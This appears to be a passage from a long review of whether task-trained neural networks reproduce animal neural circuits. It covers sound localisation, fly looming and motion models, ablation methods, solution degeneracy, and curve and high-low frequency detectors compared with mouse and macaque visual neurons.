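In the basic network, training could only choose among delays that the researchers supplied, whereas barn owls have to develop their own. In 2001, Richard Kempter and colleagues showed how owls could do this without being given correct answers. In their simulation, the timing of spikes on either side of a connection strengthens or weakens it, and the change spreads to other connections along the same nerve fibre. Together, these two processes produced an orderly map of ITDs.

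Ghosh and colleagues used gradient descent instead, which requires delays that can change in small steps. Simulated time advances in discrete ticks, so they estimated values between ticks by interpolation. Their first method trained only the delays from one ear and kept all weights at 1. Each output unit computed −Σ(u₁ − u₂)², where u₁ and u₂ are smoothed versions of the two ears' spike trains. The output was highest when the delayed signals matched.

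This network chose the correct answer out of 36 in 11.8 per cent of cases (chance is 2.8 per cent), and its average error was 19.1°. A second method, which trained weights and delays together, reduced the average error to 4.2° on a version of the task with 12 answers. In the second network, the hidden units' excitatory and inhibitory connections tended to have different delays.

Only the second result provides much evidence about which operation networks tend to learn. The formula in the first network is subtraction followed by squaring, which expands to −Σu₁² − Σu₂² + 2Σu₁u₂, so the designers had built in both cancellation and correlation, and training found suitable delays. The second network could have learned other ways to combine its inputs, but the separation of excitation and inhibition does not by itself show which one it learned.

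### Networks that hear like people

The most lifelike networks are trained on natural sounds. Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, simulated rooms with echoes and background noise, filtered the sounds as a human head and ears would, and trained networks to locate them. The networks located sounds in recordings from a real conference room about as accurately as people do in easier conditions.

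The networks also reproduced many features of human hearing without any training on human responses. They relied mainly on differences in arrival time between the ears (ITDs) for low-pitched sounds and on differences in loudness for high-pitched ones. When two clicks came from different places a moment apart, the networks located the sound at the position of the first. This precedence effect probably helps listeners ignore echoes, which arrive late and from misleading directions.

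Francl and McDermott removed training conditions one at a time to find out which mattered. Networks trained without echoes showed no precedence effect. Training without background noise mostly changed how accuracy depended on a sound's range of frequencies. Networks trained on narrow bands of noise instead of natural sounds differed most from people when the researchers swapped in a different person's ears, presumably because these networks had never learned to use the ears' filtering to judge a sound's height. All of these networks were also worse at locating real sounds.

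These results support explaining a listener's behaviour by the problems that the listener's surroundings pose, but they provide much less evidence about the operations used to locate sounds. Francl and McDermott state that their interest was not in matching the network's internal activity to the brain's and that they offer no specific hypotheses about neural circuits.

In *Models optimized for real-world tasks reveal the task-dependent necessity of precise temporal coding*, Saddler and McDermott (2024) gave similar networks more detailed simulated ears, each with 32,000 nerve fibres. In a real ear, the fibres' spikes keep time with the sound wave up to a few thousand hertz. Saddler and McDermott trained separate sets of networks with this limit at about 3,000, 1,000, 320 or 50 Hz. The average localisation error rose by 6.4° as the limit fell from 3,000 to 50 Hz, and nearly all of that increase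 came after the limit dropped below 1,000 Hz. Networks with the 1,000 Hz limit behaved most like people.

The 3,000 Hz networks could detect changes in ITD of about 20 µs in tones up to 2,500 Hz, while people lose this ability at about 1,500 Hz. Saddler and McDermott suspected that the networks combined the signals from the two ears too early, before any timing information had been lost. They built a version that first processed each ear separately and slightly blurred the timing before combining the signals. Like people, this version could not detect these changes at the higher frequencies. It located natural sounds in noise as well as the original networks did, so only the artificial test with tones distinguished the two designs.

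Networks with the 50 Hz limit still showed the precedence effect, although they had lost almost all information about the fine timing of the sound wave. Saddler and McDermott think these networks used differences in loudness at the start of the sound instead. The same behaviour can thus depend on different cues in different networks, and cross-correlation of fine timing could not explain the precedence effect in all of them.

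### Whether a harder task narrows the choice

Defenders of the shared-problem view can point out that the two studies that looked for coincidence detection used very easy tasks. Both used single-frequency tones, for which adding and subtracting are almost interchangeable. By Cao and Yamins's reasoning, locating hundreds of natural sounds among echoes should leave fewer solutions. Natural sounds also contain many frequencies at once, so an array of subtracting units is no longer equivalent to an array of adding units with different delays.

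That argument has not been tested, because studies of the most lifelike networks compared behaviour and did not identify the operations of individual units. Recent work has begun to look inside the networks, but to answer other questions. *Deep neural network model of sound localization replicates “what” and “where” representations* describes a network that learned only to locate six types of sound from 394 positions, yet its middle layer also sorted the sounds by type. Chen, Yang and Wang (2026), in *What and where manifolds emerge and align with perception*, found that orderly maps of space appeared in such networks only when the differences between sounds also carried information about location. Both findings concern how the networks arrange information that either correlation or cancellation could supply.

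Saddler and McDermott's networks would be good candidates for a direct test. Researchers could play them broadband noise with different ITDs and check whether the early units that combine input from the two ears have a central peak or a central dip. They could then silence the units for one direction and see whether the network stops reporting that direction or reports it too often. If the version that combines the ears late gave the same result as the original, that would be much stronger evidence for a shared operation than equal accuracy.

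## Whether training again gives the same circuit

The two studies that looked inside sound-locating networks found different operations, but they also used different tasks and different kinds of network. A cleaner test is to train the same network layout several times on the same task and data, changing only the random starting weights, and check whether the finished networks work in the same way. If they don't, an explanation of an animal's circuit may apply to one of these networks but not to another.

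### Two ways to detect a collision

A fruit fly has more than 200 LPLC2 neurons, which respond to looming, the growth of an object's image as the object approaches. They signal to the giant fibres, neurons that trigger an escape jump. Each LPLC2 neuron has four branches, each in a different layer, where T4 and T5 cells deliver signals about one direction of motion. Each branch extends in its layer's direction, so the branch in the rightward layer extends to the right. The neuron therefore responds best when edges move outwards from the centre of its receptive field, as they do when an object there heads straight for the fly.

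Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Shallow neural networks trained to detect collisions recover features of visual loom-selective neurons*, asked whether training networks to detect collisions would produce this layout. Each unit in their networks covered a cone of the visual field 60° wide and received the outputs of simulated correlators for four directions of motion. It weighted these signals using a separate grid for each direction, summed them and applied a threshold. Symmetry rules made the four grids rotated copies of each other, but training could make any weight positive or negative. A network had between 1 and 256 identical units pointing in different directions, and the sum of their outputs gave the probability of a collision. The training scenes showed balls on course to hit the fly, balls that would miss it, balls moving away, and surroundings that rotated as if the fly were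 turning.

Zhou and colleagues trained the networks from 200 random starting points. Roughly 5 to 15 per cent of runs got stuck with all weights close to zero. The rest reached one of two nearly opposite solutions. In the outward solution, the excitatory weights lay where LPLC2 has its branches. In the inward solution, rightward motion on the left side of the unit's field excited the unit and rightward motion on the right side inhibited it, so the unit responded best to motion towards the centre.

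An inward unit can detect collisions, although it seems better suited to objects that are moving away, whose edges shrink towards the centre. This works because most objects don't approach along the axis of any particular unit. When a ball comes from the side, its growing edge enters the unit's field and moves towards the centre. Outward units responded to balls from within about 30° of their axis, and inward units to balls from about 30° to 90° away. If balls are equally likely to come from every direction, the outward unit's range covers (1 − cos 30°)/2 of them, or 6.7 per cent, and the inward unit's range covers (cos 30°)/2, or 43.3 per cent. A single inward unit therefore did better than a single outward one. The outward solution caught up as the number of units grew, and with more than 32 units both were almost perfectly accurate.

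Only the outward solution behaved like the fly's LPLC2 neurons. It reproduced their recorded responses to expanding bars, which the inward solution could not do. As in the fly, motion near the edge of its field suppressed it, and its response followed the apparent size of the approaching ball, although it received only motion signals. Silencing an outward unit should make the network less sensitive to balls coming along that unit's axis, while silencing an inward unit should affect the network's response to balls from a wide ring of directions around the axis.

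Small changes to the units altered how often each solution appeared. In the basic networks, the ratio of outward to inward solutions stayed around 0.5 at every size. When Zhou and colleagues gave the inhibitory signals their own threshold, as the fly's inhibitory cells may have, the share of outward solutions rose from about half with one unit to almost 90 per cent with 256. When they replaced each unit's sharp threshold with a smoother curve, only the inward solution appeared in networks with fewer than 32 units.

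Zhou and colleagues also made the task harder by adding a rotating background to half of the scenes with a moving ball. Training still produced both solutions, but the outward one now performed better. This gives some support to the view that the fly's circuit is the best solution to the fly's problem, because the original task was unrealistic. A quarter of the training scenes ended in a collision, far more than a fly experiences, and the loss did not reflect that a needless jump harms a fly much less than being hit. A more realistic task might eliminate the inward solution.

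### Whether low error picks out the fly's circuit

For the looming networks, the anatomy of LPLC2 shows which solution to keep. When the animal's circuit is unknown, an obvious choice is to keep the networks that perform best. Lappalainen and colleagues found some evidence for this rule. Across their 50 flyvis models, lower task error went with more realistic direction selectivity, with a correlation of 0.60. They suggested that researchers might use task error to rank models by how likely they are to predict neural activity correctly, and they based most of their own predictions on the ten models with the lowest error.

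Karaneen, Schomburg and Chklovskii (2026), in *Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*, tested the rule by training new sets of flyvis models under nominally identical conditions. Task performance was similar across models, but the group with the lowest error did not reliably have the fly's tuning. Small changes in the performance figures could reorder the groups. Karaneen and colleagues conclude that task error alone can't identify a mechanism.

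Both findings can be true. A correlation of 0.60 accounts for 36 per cent of the variation between models, and much of that could come from the contrast between good models and poor ones. Choosing among good models is harder. In the original set, the group whose T4c units preferred upward motion, as in the fly, had an average error only 0.019 below that of the group with the reversed preference. If retraining typically shifted each group's average by 0.02 at random, the gap between them would typically shift by 0.028, more than its original size, and the group with the reversed preference would have the lower error about one time in four.

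The correlation also measured how strongly cells prefer one direction over its opposite, and a T4c unit that prefers downward motion can be as selective as one that prefers upward motion. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) checked the preferred directions of the four T4 and four T5 subtypes in all 50 published models, 400 cases in total. With drifting gratings, 190 preferred directions were within 45° of the fly's standard layout, compared with 100 expected by chance. Another 92 were within 45° of the opposite direction, and the remaining 118 were closer to perpendicular to the standard direction. Moving edges also produced 190 matches.

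Models with lower error did somewhat better on this test. In the ten models with the lowest error, 51 of 80 directions matched when Dhawan used moving edges. Across all 50 models, though, the correlation between error and the number of matching subtypes was only −0.33. Even this figure is uncertain, because the published files don't show exactly how the error was calculated or whether the film clips used to calculate it were kept out of training. If the models were trained on those clips, a model could rank highly partly because it had fitted them.

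### Illusions with and without the fly's wiring

Dhawan also trained ordinary convolutional networks, with none of the fly's wiring, to estimate motion in the same film. Their three sizes ranged from 8,161 parameters, the same number as flyvis and its decoder combined, to nearly a million. If flyvis made the same mistakes as a fly and these networks did not, that would suggest that something specific to flyvis, perhaps the wiring, gives it part of the fly's mechanism.

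One such mistake is the reverse-phi illusion, in which flies and people see a pattern move backward when it swaps light and dark at each step forward. A correlator predicts this because b is now an inverted copy of the earlier a, which makes the product a′b negative. Geometry also explains the illusion, because swapping the light and dark stripes of a grating that repeats every 30° is the same as shifting it by 15°. A step of 4° forward plus a swap therefore looks the same as a step of 11° backward.

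Dhawan tested the networks with a version of the reverse-phi illusion that physiologists had shown to flies. Every other stripe stays grey in this version, and Dhawan used two stripe widths and six speeds. Between 1 and 46 of the 50 flyvis models reversed direction, depending on the width and speed. The convolutional networks reversed too. For a grating that repeated every 90° and moved at 66° per second, all ten of the small and medium ones reversed, compared with 37 of the 50 flyvis models. This fits the mathematical argument that nearly any smooth motion detector acts like a correlator when signals are weak. Reverse-phi is therefore poor evidence that a network detects motion with the same parts as the fly.

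A more demanding test uses a stationary pattern whose brightness rises gradually across the visual field, drops sharply and rises again. Flies turn as if the pattern were moving, and silencing T4 and T5 makes them turn much less. Before running the test, Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 flyvis models would signal motion in the direction that flies turn, and that this direction would reverse when the pattern was reversed. Three models gave the right direction for one version of the pattern, and three others did for the reversed version. No convolutional network passed for either version. The median response in flyvis was less than 3 per cent of its response to a moving grating.

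Training may have suppressed the illusion, because the loss penalises a network for detecting motion in a still scene. Dhawan didn't test this explanation, and also had to guess the brightness values because those from the fly experiment weren't available. Still, a network with the fly's wiring, trained on a motion task, did not reproduce a response that depends on T4 and T5, the cells whose tuning has been the main evidence for flyvis.

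Altering the input did not clearly distinguish the two kinds of network either. Dhawan searched for the smallest change in brightness that reversed a network's estimate. In flyvis, the change had to be 21 to 27 per cent of the grating's contrast. The smallest convolutional networks usually needed about half as much, but the larger ones needed almost as much as flyvis.

### Silencing cells in 50 models

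Blocking T4 and T5 cells abolishes a fly's responses to motion. To see whether flyvis depends on them in the same way, Dhawan silenced all eight subtypes and showed each model eight clips of moving gratings. Dhawan counted the response to a clip as preserved if the estimated direction stayed within 45° of the intact model's and the estimated speed stayed between half and twice the intact model's.

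| Clips preserved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 18 | 6 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Silencing T4 and T5 abolished most of the tested behaviour in 40 of the 50 models. Dhawan had predicted this for all 50. The 40 successes are weaker evidence than they seem, because the decoder reads 34 cell types directly and eight of those are T4 and T5 types. Silencing them could therefore disrupt the decoder even if the rest of the circuit hardly used them. The ten exceptions are easier to interpret, because other cells in those models must carry enough information for the decoder to recover some of the motion.

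Ignoring the decoder, Dhawan then looked for the smallest set of cell types that would keep T4 and T5 tuned. A set passed if at least six of the eight subtypes kept roughly their preferred direction and at least half of their selectivity. The 32 types that anatomists assign to the motion pathways passed in only 4 of the 50 models. Random sets of the same size did far worse, keeping no subtype tuned in 989 of 1,000 draws.

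Another search started with 21 cell types, including the photoreceptors, T4 and T5, and added others one at a time. It found a sufficient set within 15 additions in 25 models and failed in the other 25. Mi1 was in all 25 sufficient sets, TmY15 in 23 and Mi4 in 17. TmY15 is not part of the standard account of the motion pathways. Task error was not noticeably different between models where the search succeeded and models where it failed, so choosing the best performers would not have avoided the problem.

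The successful sets may also preserve less than the result suggests. Dhawan compared each model with its own intact version, which might itself have the wrong tuning. Selectivity is a ratio, (R₁ − R₂)/(|R₁| + |R₂|), where R₁ and R₂ are the responses to the preferred and opposite directions. It stays at 0.67 even if responses of 10 and 2 shrink to 0.1 and 0.02. When Dhawan also required the difference between the two responses to stay between half and twice its original size, only two of the six sets checked still passed.

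### What replaces a removed signal

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the missing signal. Suppose a unit fires when its total input exceeds 4, and one connection supplies 5 during leftward motion and 5.1 during rightward motion. Setting that connection to zero removes its whole signal and may silence the unit, which makes the connection look essential for detecting direction. Replacing the signal with its average, 5.05, removes only the information about direction. This hardly changes the unit's output, so the connection looks unimportant.

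Averages can also reveal the direction of motion, because a connection that prefers rightward motion carries more current, on average, during a rightward clip. When Dhawan used averages from the test clips themselves, a search through the 604 connections between cell types found a set that preserved at least six of the eight clips in 16 of 20 cases. These sets typically had four or five connections, and only three of them contained any path from the photoreceptors to the decoder. In the other 13, the image could not reach the decoder, so the answer came from the averages.

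With zeros instead of averages, no set of up to 60 connections preserved six clips in any of the ten models tested. A researcher could therefore have concluded from the same models that motion detection needs four connections or hundreds. For single connections, Dhawan mainly used averages from clips showing motion in other directions.

The way a connection is removed also matters when its effect is estimated rather than measured. Removing every connection in turn takes a long time, so engineers often estimate the effects from how steeply the output changes with each connection's strength. Estimates designed for setting a connection to zero correlated at only 0.13 with the measured effects of replacing its signal with an average from other clips. After Dhawan adapted the estimates to that replacement, the correlation rose to 0.87.

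Setting a cell's output to zero is usually the closer match to experiments on living flies, because blocking a cell's output genetically also removes its steady signal. Steady signals, such as Mi9's inhibition of the T4 cell in the dark, can be part of the mechanism.

### Recordings that narrow the choice

When the task and the wiring leave several circuits possible, recordings from the animal can rule some of them out. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many recordings this takes. They used one recurrent network as a stand-in for a brain and gave a second network the same connections but not the same unit properties, such as how strongly each unit responds to its input. A connectome also leaves out these properties. They trained the second network to reproduce the activity of a few units in the first,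 then compared the activity of the remaining units.

Recordings from a few units were enough to predict the activity of the others well above chance, but only when the wiring was known. The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the activity contained, not on the size of the network. For example, if 1,000 units all carry mixtures of the same three signals and the wiring reveals the mixtures, recording three units determines the activity of the other 997, provided that none of the three repeats what the other two show. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory also estimates which neurons to record first. They applied it to networks based on the wiring of a larval fly's movement circuit and an adult fly's heading circuit.

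Recording from the T4c cell is useful for flyvis because the cell's preference for upward motion also settles whether Mi4 and Mi9 prefer light or dark. Predictions based on the connectome need such checks. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that Thomas Clandinin and Timothy Currier found mismatches between these predictions and recordings from fly neurons, although the predictions were largely right about what the cells respond to.

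Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, showed how much knowing a circuit's wiring can add to recordings of its activity. They had a language model write and improve programs that predicted the activity of 36 neural units in a simulated zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. On familiar patterns of motion, the best program's error was almost ten times lower than that of standard forecasting methods. The program did much worse on a new pattern, and it relied on connections between units that were not connected in the simulated fish.

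In a second search, the language model also received a list of the connections, but not their strengths or signs. The best program from this search performed much better on the new pattern. It recovered which connections were excitatory and which were inhibitory, and its error in connection strengths was more than 30 times smaller. Flyvis needed to be given the signs, but its training used no recordings.

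These methods help researchers build accurate models of an animal. They provide little evidence that a shared problem produces a shared circuit, because the wiring and the recordings both come from the animal. If researchers train 50 models and discard every one that doesn't match the fly, the rest match partly because of that selection.

### Whether harder tasks make networks more alike

According to the contravariance principle, fewer systems can perform a harder task, so retrained networks should become more alike as their task gets harder. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) tested this prediction on 3,400 recurrent networks trained to store bits, compare two values across a delay, generate sine waves or track their position from movement signals. They compared the networks' activity over time, their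 weights, and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training.

Huang and Rajan made the tasks harder by adding inputs and outputs, lengthening the delay or setting extra goals. As the principle predicts, activity became more alike across training runs, and so did behaviour on the longer sequences, but the weights became less alike. They suggest that a harder task forces the weights to move further from their random starting values, so the weights from separate runs end up further apart.

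Huang and Rajan found that larger networks resembled one another more than smaller ones did in activity, weights and behaviour, once they had controlled for how much the networks reshaped their activity during training. Penalties that pushed weights to zero or limited activity to a few patterns also made the networks more alike. The result for size contradicts a natural reading of the principle, in which larger networks should vary more because spare units leave room for different solutions. A small network may therefore be a worse place to look for a reproducible circuit than Cao and Yamins's argument about barely adequate networks suggests.

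Networks with different weights can produce the same output. In Huang and Rajan's networks, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit, along with its bias, leaves the output unchanged. Biological models can also produce similar output with different parameters, which biologists call degeneracy. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* describes 100 such models of a small rhythm-generating circuit in crustaceans.

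Huang and Rajan's results still support part of the contravariance principle. Harder tasks make networks' overall patterns of activity more alike, at least when the tasks are based on memory and timing. But their measure does not match individual units between networks, so it can't establish that two networks have the same parts or would respond the same way to losing one. Using an animal's circuit to explain a trained network requires that closer match. The looming networks allow a more direct comparison of parts. In those networks, the harder task changed which of the two solutions performed better but eliminated neither.

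However, the variety is limited. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that the networks' solutions to each task fell into a handful of types, which often became visible only when the researchers tested the networks outside their training range. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks with adaptive time constants* (2026) also reports several internal structures for one task and one loss, but some features appeared in most runs. An explanation might therefore apply to one type of solution or to the features that all the runs share, and identifying those shared features requires comparing more than one trained network.

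Training runs can agree on one solution even when others exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a search for solutions that ordinary training misses. The researchers trained a network on a task, then trained a second network with a penalty whenever weighted sums of the first network's activity could predict the second's, and repeated the process. Ordinary networks often hold information in stable patterns of activity, but the new networks solved the same tasks with patterns that kept changing. Some also did better under difficult conditions that were not part of training.

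Ordinary training had missed these solutions even though the tasks allowed them. Networks can therefore reach the same solution because gradient descent favours simple ones, even when the task allows others. Evolution may not have the same bias, so 50 networks with the same solution could still differ from the fly.

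## Whether a unit's preferred stimulus reveals its job

Physiologists often name a neuron after the stimulus that excites it most. Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells became known as "edge detectors" this way, and many comparisons between animals and trained networks also label units by their preferred stimulus. But networks that perform a task equally well can contain different circuits, so a familiar preference may not show what a unit contributes. Researchers can check a unit's contribution more easily in an artificial network than in an animal, because they can read every connection and change any unit.

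### Bar detectors in a network that measures curvature

Most cells in the visual cortex prefer oriented bars or edges, although the boundaries of objects are rare in images. In *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*, Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) noted that the same cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and gradual changes in brightness, and asked whether these weaker responses carry useful information too.

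To explore whether a unit's preferred stimulus reveals its job, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988), in *Network model of shape-from-shading*, trained a network to estimate the curvature of a surface from its shading. At any point, a surface bends most along one direction and least along the direction at right angles to it, and these two curvatures describe its local shape. The curvatures are hard to estimate because brightness also depends on where the light comes from and how the surface is tilted. Lehky and Sejnowski reported that the trained network's hidden units had receptive fields much like those of the cortex's supposed bar and edge detectors.

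A simple example shows how a bar detector can measure curvature. Take an upright matte cylinder of radius r, lit from the viewer's direction. At a horizontal distance x from its middle, its brightness is √(1 − x²/r²). Suppose a unit takes the brightness at the middle and subtracts the average brightness at two points 0.5 cm to either side:

| Stimulus | Middle | Sides | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
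| Flat surface | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cylinder, radius 2 cm | 1 | 0.968 | 0.032 |
| Cylinder, radius 1 cm | 1 | 0.866 | 0.134 |
| Narrow white bar on black | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a network that receives only images of smooth surfaces, this unit's useful responses are the small ones, which rise with curvature. An experimenter would probably call it a bar detector, however, because the bar excites it more than seven times as strongly as the sharper cylinder does.

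Lehky and Sejnowski argued that a unit's function depends on both its receptive field and its projective field, meaning the units that receive its output and the weights of those connections. With the same receptive field, the unit in the table helps measure curvature if it feeds an output that signals curvature, and helps detect bars if it feeds one that signals bars.

Their result shows that the same kind of tuning can serve different jobs, not that simple cells measure curvature. This fits the later finding that first-layer filters depend little on whether a network's labels are meaningful. The argument didn't need an ablation because it was based on what the network was for and where its signals went.

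### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) studied ten units in InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They chose to study curve detection partly because it is only a modest step beyond detecting edges with a Gabor-like filter, and partly because artificial curves are easy to generate. Experiments on curve-selective neurons in animals inspired some of their tests.

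One of their methods was feature visualisation. It starts with an image of random noise, then repeatedly calculates how changing each pixel would affect a unit's activity and adjusts the pixels to increase that activity. This is gradient ascent, which works like the gradient descent used in training, except that it increases a quantity instead of reducing it and, in this case, changes the image instead of the weights. For all ten units it produced curves, even when the researchers added a reward for images that differed from one another.

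For one of the ten units, many of the photographs that excited it most showed clocks, so looking only at those photographs would have been misleading. To find out what the unit responded to more generally, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing its activity, according to whether they contained a matching curve, an imperfect one, an opposing one or none. When the unit was strongly active, the image nearly always contained a matching curve. But it was active in only about 11 per cent of cases, and usually weakly.

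The researchers therefore weighted each response by its size. If a unit responds with a strength of 1 to each of 90 images and 100 to another, the last image accounts for 100/190, or 53 per cent, of its total output. By this measure, matching and imperfect curves accounted for 55 per cent of the real unit's output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the rest to faint curves that the labelling missed. They may be right, but they reached this explanation by examining images that hadn't fitted their hypothesis.

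Drawings gave clearer results. The best drawn curves raised the units' activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above average. Each unit preferred one orientation and responded less as the curve rotated away from that orientation. Colour and brightness made little difference. The units also responded weakly to straight edges and angles. A tiny change in a curve sometimes changed the response greatly.

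In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then worked out how the network builds these detectors. Gabor-like filters feed line detectors, which feed early curve detectors, and both of these feed the final curve detectors. A curve detector gives positive weights to lines that lie along its preferred arc. The researchers wrote a program that followed this plan to fill in the weights of a new network, which had hundreds of units across five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Its curve detectors responded much like the trained ones across a range of sizes and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well.

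The reconstruction is strong evidence that the proposed wiring is enough to produce the tuning. It also meets the standard set by philosophers of mechanism, because each step of the explanation corresponds to particular units and weights. It predicts that a curve-selective neuron in an animal collects signals from line-selective neurons arranged along its preferred arc. Physiologists can test this prediction, but a matching tuning curve would not be enough to confirm it.

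Networks and animals may also share one odd detail. The curve detectors respond more strongly when short lines stick out at right angles to the curve. Cammarata and colleagues mention that another team searched for images that excite a neuron in a macaque's V4, an intermediate visual area, and found that one of the best was a circle with lines sticking out of it. Sharing this unexpected detail would be more informative than sharing a preference for curves, which any good visual system might have. But the evidence from the monkey is weak, and no explanation is clearly better than the others.

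The ten units are also a favourable sample, because the researchers picked a family they could recognise from the 480 units in the layer. In the next layer, one unit seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had confusing responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Drawn curves alone would have suggested the wrong description of this unit, as photographs of clocks would have for the earlier one.

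### A detector found first in a network

In the layer before those ten curve detectors, InceptionV1 has 15 units that nobody had predicted. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes them as responding to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse or blurred detail on the other. For example, they respond to a sharp hummingbird in front of a blurred background. Each unit responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 cover every orientation.

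The incoming weights show how they work. Two groups of earlier units supply most of the input, one responding to fine detail and the other to coarse detail, with little regard for orientation. Where a detector receives excitation from one group, it receives inhibition from the other. If H and L are the amounts of fine and coarse detail, a detector that prefers fine detail on the left computes roughly

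D = [H(left) − L(left) + L(right) − H(right)]

where the brackets set negative values to zero. With an amount of 1 for whichever kind of detail is present on each side, D is 2 for fine detail on the left and coarse on the right, and 0 for the reverse. It is also 0 for a uniform texture.

In the next layer, eight of the 20 units with the strongest connections from these detectors help to detect boundaries. Many of them respond in the same way whichever side has the fine detail. Adding D to the output of its mirror-image partner would produce this result, since the sum is 2 in both cases. The detectors also respond to changes of detail within an object, such as where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen, so they are not boundary detectors themselves. Their preferred stimulus correctly identifies the feature they detect, but the projective field was needed to show that the network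 uses it mainly to find boundaries.

The evidence about how the network uses a unit comes from reading weights. A more direct test is to remove the unit and see which images the network gets wrong. Olah reported such a test in 2020 for a different InceptionV1 unit, which responds to the heads and necks of animals facing right. Without it, the network misclassified animals facing right, so in this case the unit's tuning did predict the errors.

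Similar high–low frequency detectors appear in AlexNet and two other image networks, all between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the layers. In the networks whose weights the researchers examined, the detectors again combined a fine-detail group with a coarse-detail group. The researchers suggested that animals might also commonly use changes in detail.

### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

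Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found neurons with a similar preference in mouse V1 (*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*). They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons, then trained convolutional networks overnight to predict each neuron's responses. Across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice, the median noise-adjusted correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71.

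The researchers used these models to design the image that should excite each neuron most. They then designed 20 more images for each neuron, as different from one another as possible, that should each produce at least 85 per cent of the maximum response. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 per cent of the response to the best image, somewhat below the prediction.

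Many neurons had a two-part receptive field. One part responded to a fixed pattern, and the other responded to a particular texture even when its position shifted. The neurons responded to images built on this plan 86 per cent as strongly as to the original varied images. They responded only 31 per cent as strongly to images built as if the whole receptive field responded to a movable texture. Both parts contributed. Erasing the fixed part of a neuron's best image reduced the response to 74 per cent, and erasing the variable part reduced it to 33 per cent.

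In about 77 per cent of neurons, the variable part preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues also tested the model neurons, but not the mice, on scenes in which striped gratings replaced the objects and backgrounds. Of these model neurons, 99.1 per cent responded most to an image containing a boundary, and 39.2 per cent preferred a boundary where only the width of the stripes changed. The effect of detail was much weaker in natural photographs, where the predicted response had a median correlation of 0.09 with the fineness of detail in the variable part and −0.14 with that in the fixed part.

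Ding and colleagues note the close parallel with high–low frequency detectors. Those detectors had raised the possibility of a similar feature in animals, and the search in mice found something like it without assuming it in advance. But no one had used the network's wiring to predict the neurons' wiring. In InceptionV1, both groups of inputs respond to a general level of detail, whereas the fixed part of a mouse neuron's field depends on a specific pattern. Replacing that pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55 per cent.

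Andreas Tolias, one of the researchers, said in a statement from the University of Göttingen that such signals are what an animal needs to separate an object from its background. That is a plausible job for the two-part neurons, but the experiments changed only the images, not the neurons. Researchers could test the idea by silencing these neurons and checking whether a mouse can still find objects by their texture.

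Ding and colleagues examined 706 connected pairs of neurons in a mouse whose V1 other researchers had recorded from and partly mapped with an electron microscope. The receiving neurons tended to tolerate more variation in the image than the neurons that sent them signals, much as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for other cells in V1. As the map becomes more complete, it could show whether a two-part neuron also collects fine and coarse detail from two separate groups of inputs.

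### Neurons with a least preferred stimulus

A preferred stimulus can be an incomplete description even of a neuron with simple tuning. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) built similar models of macaque neurons and looked for the images that excite each neuron most and least. The models were accurate enough to use for 443 of the 453 neurons they recorded in V1 and 205 of the 394 in V4.

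Many of these neurons fire steadily even when the animal looks at a grey screen. One visual feature raises their firing and a different, equally specific feature lowers it. Images between these two extremes produce intermediate responses. Karantzas and colleagues found the same pattern in mice. They adjusted the images to have equal overall contrast, but say they cannot completely rule out an effect of contrast on the suppression.

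A typical unit in an image network works differently. The curve detector with the clock photographs has an average input of about −200 before its threshold is applied. A curve facing the opposite way lowers the input further, but the output is zero in either case, so later units receive no information about the change. The preferred stimulus therefore describes most of what such a unit passes on, while it leaves out half of what a steadily firing neuron passes on. Artificial units can work like these neurons if their resting activity is high enough, as in the sound-locating network whose hidden units fired steadily except near one delay.

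### Units with several unrelated preferences

Some units have no single preferred stimulus. *Zoom In* describes a unit in InceptionV1 that responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. A physiologist who had found only the responses to cats might have mistaken it for a cat detector.

One explanation is that a network can represent more features than it has units if each feature uses a combination of units. Suppose four units represent six features, and each feature activates a different pair of units. Every unit then responds to three features. A later unit can still detect the feature that uses units 1 and 2 by calculating

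u₁ + u₂ − u₃ − u₄

This value is 2 when that feature is present alone and 0 or −2 when any other is present alone. The scheme fails when two features together activate all four units, because three different pairs of features can do this. It therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

In this example, ablating unit 1 weakens the signals for all three features that used it but doesn't completely remove any of them. The feature that used units 1 and 2, for instance, now activates only unit 2, so the result of the calculation above falls from 2 to 1. In a network like this, neither a unit's preferred stimuli nor the effect of removing it points to a single job.

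Sparse autoencoders are networks designed to recover the underlying features. Like Olshausen and Field's program, they are trained to describe their input accurately using few patterns at a time, but their input is the activity of a whole layer instead of the pixels of a photograph. Each pattern is a combination of units, and there are usually more patterns than units.

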